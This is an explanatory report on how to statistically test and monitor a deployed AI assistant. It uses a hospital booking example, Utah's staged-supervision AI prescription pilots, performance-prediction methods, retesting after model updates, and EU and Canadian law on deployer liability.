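Usually the versions of a request are only partly alike. Statisticians then divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 messages count as about 545 independent cases and the limit on the failure rate is about 0.55%. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count only the 300 original requests.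 Anthropic's election test had over 200 questions in three wordings each, so by this rule it would count as about 200 cases.

A small group can also have a high failure rate when the overall rate is low. If 1% of patients book through a carer, a random sample of 3,000 bookings contains about 30 from carers. Even if all 30 are right, the upper limit on the failure rate for carers is about 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 carer bookings, all of them right. A random sample would need 30,000 bookings to include that many, so the hospital should collect carer bookings deliberately. It then has to weight each group by its true share of traffic when calculating the overall rate.

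Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so if the hospital checks 20 groups, it can expect about one misleading limit. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits at once, it can require 99.75% confidence in each. This changes the 3 in the formula to about 6, which doubles the number of cases needed.

Reading thousands of conversations is slow, so testers often have another language model grade them. If the grader recognises only 70% of wrong bookings, 3,000 cases with no reported failures count as only about 2,100, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.14%. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good bookings, people will have to check about 30 false alarms in 3,000 cases to find the 3 or so real failures expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The grader in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time,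 which is good enough to compare models that differ by tens of points but far too inaccurate to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The hospital can estimate how many errors the grader misses by planting wrong bookings among the test cases. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, especially if the grader is similar to the assistant and misreads the same messages. A program can check bookings by comparing the entry in the database with the one the clerk made, so graders are needed only for things like the wording of refusals.

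### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing an AI system on real patients in stages. In October 2026, the state allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments. It must block or hand over anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a medical reason to avoid the drugs.

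ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians reduce their supervision in three stages as the system builds a track record. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

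If no bad prescriptions were found, the upper limit on their rate would be about 3% after 100 patients and about 0.6% after 500. When the system starts prescribing without prior approval, there could therefore still be up to 15 bad prescriptions among the next 500 patients. A daily review limits how long each would go unnoticed. This seems a reasonable way to gather evidence for a cream that might irritate the skin, but it would be much less reasonable for a drug that could do serious harm within a day.

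The state requires physicians to agree with at least 95% of the system's prescriptions and allows no missed "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as minors. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the 95% requirement, but the upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate would be about 10%. Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm, because two good doctors might choose different creams, and a busy reviewer might approve a bad prescription because the system suggested it. The same problem applies to Nolla Health's report that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases.

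The Utah Office of AI Policy also describes heavier supervision in the first stage than ASCO AI in Oncology does. Two physicians approve each prescription, and the system can move on only after "hundreds of cases". The later reviews are weekly and then monthly, rather than daily and then weekly. If the state's version applies to Nolla Health exactly as written, the first stage provides stronger evidence than 100 patients would, but a bad prescription could go unnoticed for longer afterwards.

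Excluded patients are rare. If two of the first 100 applicants were pregnant and the system caught both, the upper limit on its rate of missing pregnant applicants would be about 78%. Because the exclusions are fixed rules, the company can also test the system on thousands of invented patients. Such a test can't establish whether real applicants answer the questions truthfully or whether the system judges severity correctly from their photographs.

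Another Utah pilot has changed its rules to address this problem. Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions, originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total before supervision could loosen, but now needs 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, one common type of drug could have supplied nearly all the evidence. A clean record of 250 gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate for each group, though the state still has to approve looser supervision. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication, has to meet a stricter agreement rate. Physicians check its first 250 renewals in advance and have to agree with more than 98% of them, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Four disagreements would still meet that requirement and would give an upper limit of about 3.6%.

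Utah's agreements are also relevant to the claim that doubtful cases reach a person. Each one lists conditions under which the system must stop and hand over to a human, and patients can ask for a human at any time without giving a reason. The state treats a handover as correct behaviour and writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing from making fewer handovers. The hospital could easily encourage fewer handovers by judging its assistant on the share of bookings it completes without a clerk.

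### Predicting performance on untried tasks

The hospital can't test every kind of booking, but some researchers try to predict a model's success on new tasks from its results on others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales that describe what a task demands, such as the amount of specialised knowledge or the difficulty of the reasoning. A language model rates each question on every scale. The tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which its chance of success falls to 50%. A predictor trained on the question ratings estimates whether the tested model will answer a new question correctly.

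This method predicted results more accurately than methods that used only the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from the predictor's training. It also gives reasons for its predictions, so the hospital might learn that bookings for several family members fail because they need more planning. But the predictions apply only to a model used under the conditions of the original tests. GPT-5.4 solved none of the Whitespace problems in EsoLang-Bench when it was not run as an agent and all of them when it was, so a predictor trained on the non-agent results would have been badly wrong about the agent.

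Another approach predicts a model's accuracy on new messages without checking its answers. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use familiar data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new answers above that same threshold is their prediction of the model's accuracy on the new messages.

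This method can underestimate a fall in accuracy, as the invented figures for the hospital's new clinic show. The assistant was right on 86% of familiar requests, and interpolating between the thresholds in that example puts 86% of its answers above a confidence of about 65%. After the shift, about 80% of answers were still above 65%, so the method would predict 80% accuracy. The actual accuracy was 66%. The method would miss most of the fall because the assistant had become overconfident. Garg and colleagues show that any such method has to make assumptions about the shift, and unchecked messages aren't enough to confirm them.

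Predictions of either kind can help the hospital decide where to look first, but they can't replace the 3,000 checked cases. If the predictions suggest that the model handles family bookings poorly, the hospital should collect more of those bookings.

### Monitoring after launch

A clean test result applies only to the period in which the hospital collected the cases. Patients, clinics and software change afterwards, so someone has to keep checking a random sample of bookings. Suppose a clerk checks 20 of each day's 200 bookings and the failure rate rises to 2%. The clerk would need to check about 148 bookings, which takes just over a week, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. By then, the assistant will have made about 30 wrong bookings. Checking 40 a day would halve the delay.

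A sudden rise in handovers, refusals or repeated messages from the same patient may indicate a problem before anybody has checked a booking. A plausible but wrong answer, such as outdated directions to a clinic, produces no such signal, and the hospital may only discover it when a patient goes to the wrong place. The hospital should therefore record complaints and missed appointments alongside the assistant's logs, and add each confirmed failure to its tests.

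The Utah Office of AI Policy requires monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports covering agreement with physicians, handovers, hard stops and complaints. In the pilot's last stage, physicians must audit at least 10% of prescriptions. A company must report a critical failure or severe harm within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full review by physicians. This last rule is worth copying, because a hospital with no staff to take over the bookings can't easily switch off an assistant that has started to fail.

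### Retesting after a change

The assistant can also change without any decision by the hospital, when the provider updates the model or its filters. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that, during a study of election answers, Google AI began replacing some of its written summaries with lists of links around February 2, 2026. Results from before and after that date therefore describe different products. Anthropic updated the default instructions on its website to improve answers to requests for voting advice, so tests made before the update may not describe the current version. Fixed, dated versions of a model make such changes easier to manage, but only until the provider retires those versions.

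After an update, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same cases and look at each case where the result changed. Suppose the old version got 2,970 of 3,000 bookings right and the new one gets 2,975 right. The new version could have corrected 25 bookings and gotten 20 others wrong that the old version got right. If all 20 involve the same clinic, the update is a serious problem for that clinic's patients.

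This comparison can also save work. If both versions write the same query for 2,900 of the 3,000 bookings, the clerk's earlier checks still apply to those, provided the right answers haven't changed, and only the other 100 need a fresh check. This works less well for conversations, because any difference in the assistant's first reply can lead a patient to respond differently.

Test cases become less informative each time the engineers use them to improve the prompt. Suppose the assistant fails on six bookings, the engineers add a line to the prompt for each, and the next run has no failures. The limit of 3/n no longer applies, because the engineers fitted the prompt to those cases. The hospital needs a second set that the engineers never see. Utah takes a similar precaution. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants whose products include generative AI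 submit a list of the test cases they used to try to break the product, and the state also gets access to the product and tries to break it itself.

### Legal duties and liability

In the European Union, the AI Act (2024) ties many of a provider's duties to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. This definition is similar to a statement of operating conditions. The provider specifies the purpose in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so an advertisement can widen it. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse outside that purpose. Before putting such a system on the market, they must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance and suited to the intended purpose.

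Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. A deployer that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An assistant that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, but the Act lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency as high-risk. A hospital that adds a few lines to the prompt to let its assistant decide who needs to be seen first could therefore take on far heavier obligations.

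These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. Under amendments that the EU's legislators agreed in May 2026, they apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A simpler rule already requires that people using any chatbot can tell they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

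A deployer can be liable for wrong answers without any special law on AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly promised a customer a bereavement discount, although another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected that argument and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to keep its information accurate, and that a customer could not be expected to know which part of the site was right.

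The tribunal awarded only C$650.88. It hears small claims in British Columbia, so its decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) still expect South African courts to find the reasoning persuasive, although no reported case there has tested it (*An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*). The chatbot answered the customer in November 2022, so it was probably not a modern language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. If the hospital's assistant sends a patient to the wrong clinic, a correct address elsewhere on the website may not protect the hospital.

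Utah has settled some of these questions by contract. In its pilots, a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The agreements relax only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla Health's system is also a medical device under federal law. If it is, the US Food and Drug Administration might have to review it before patients use it.
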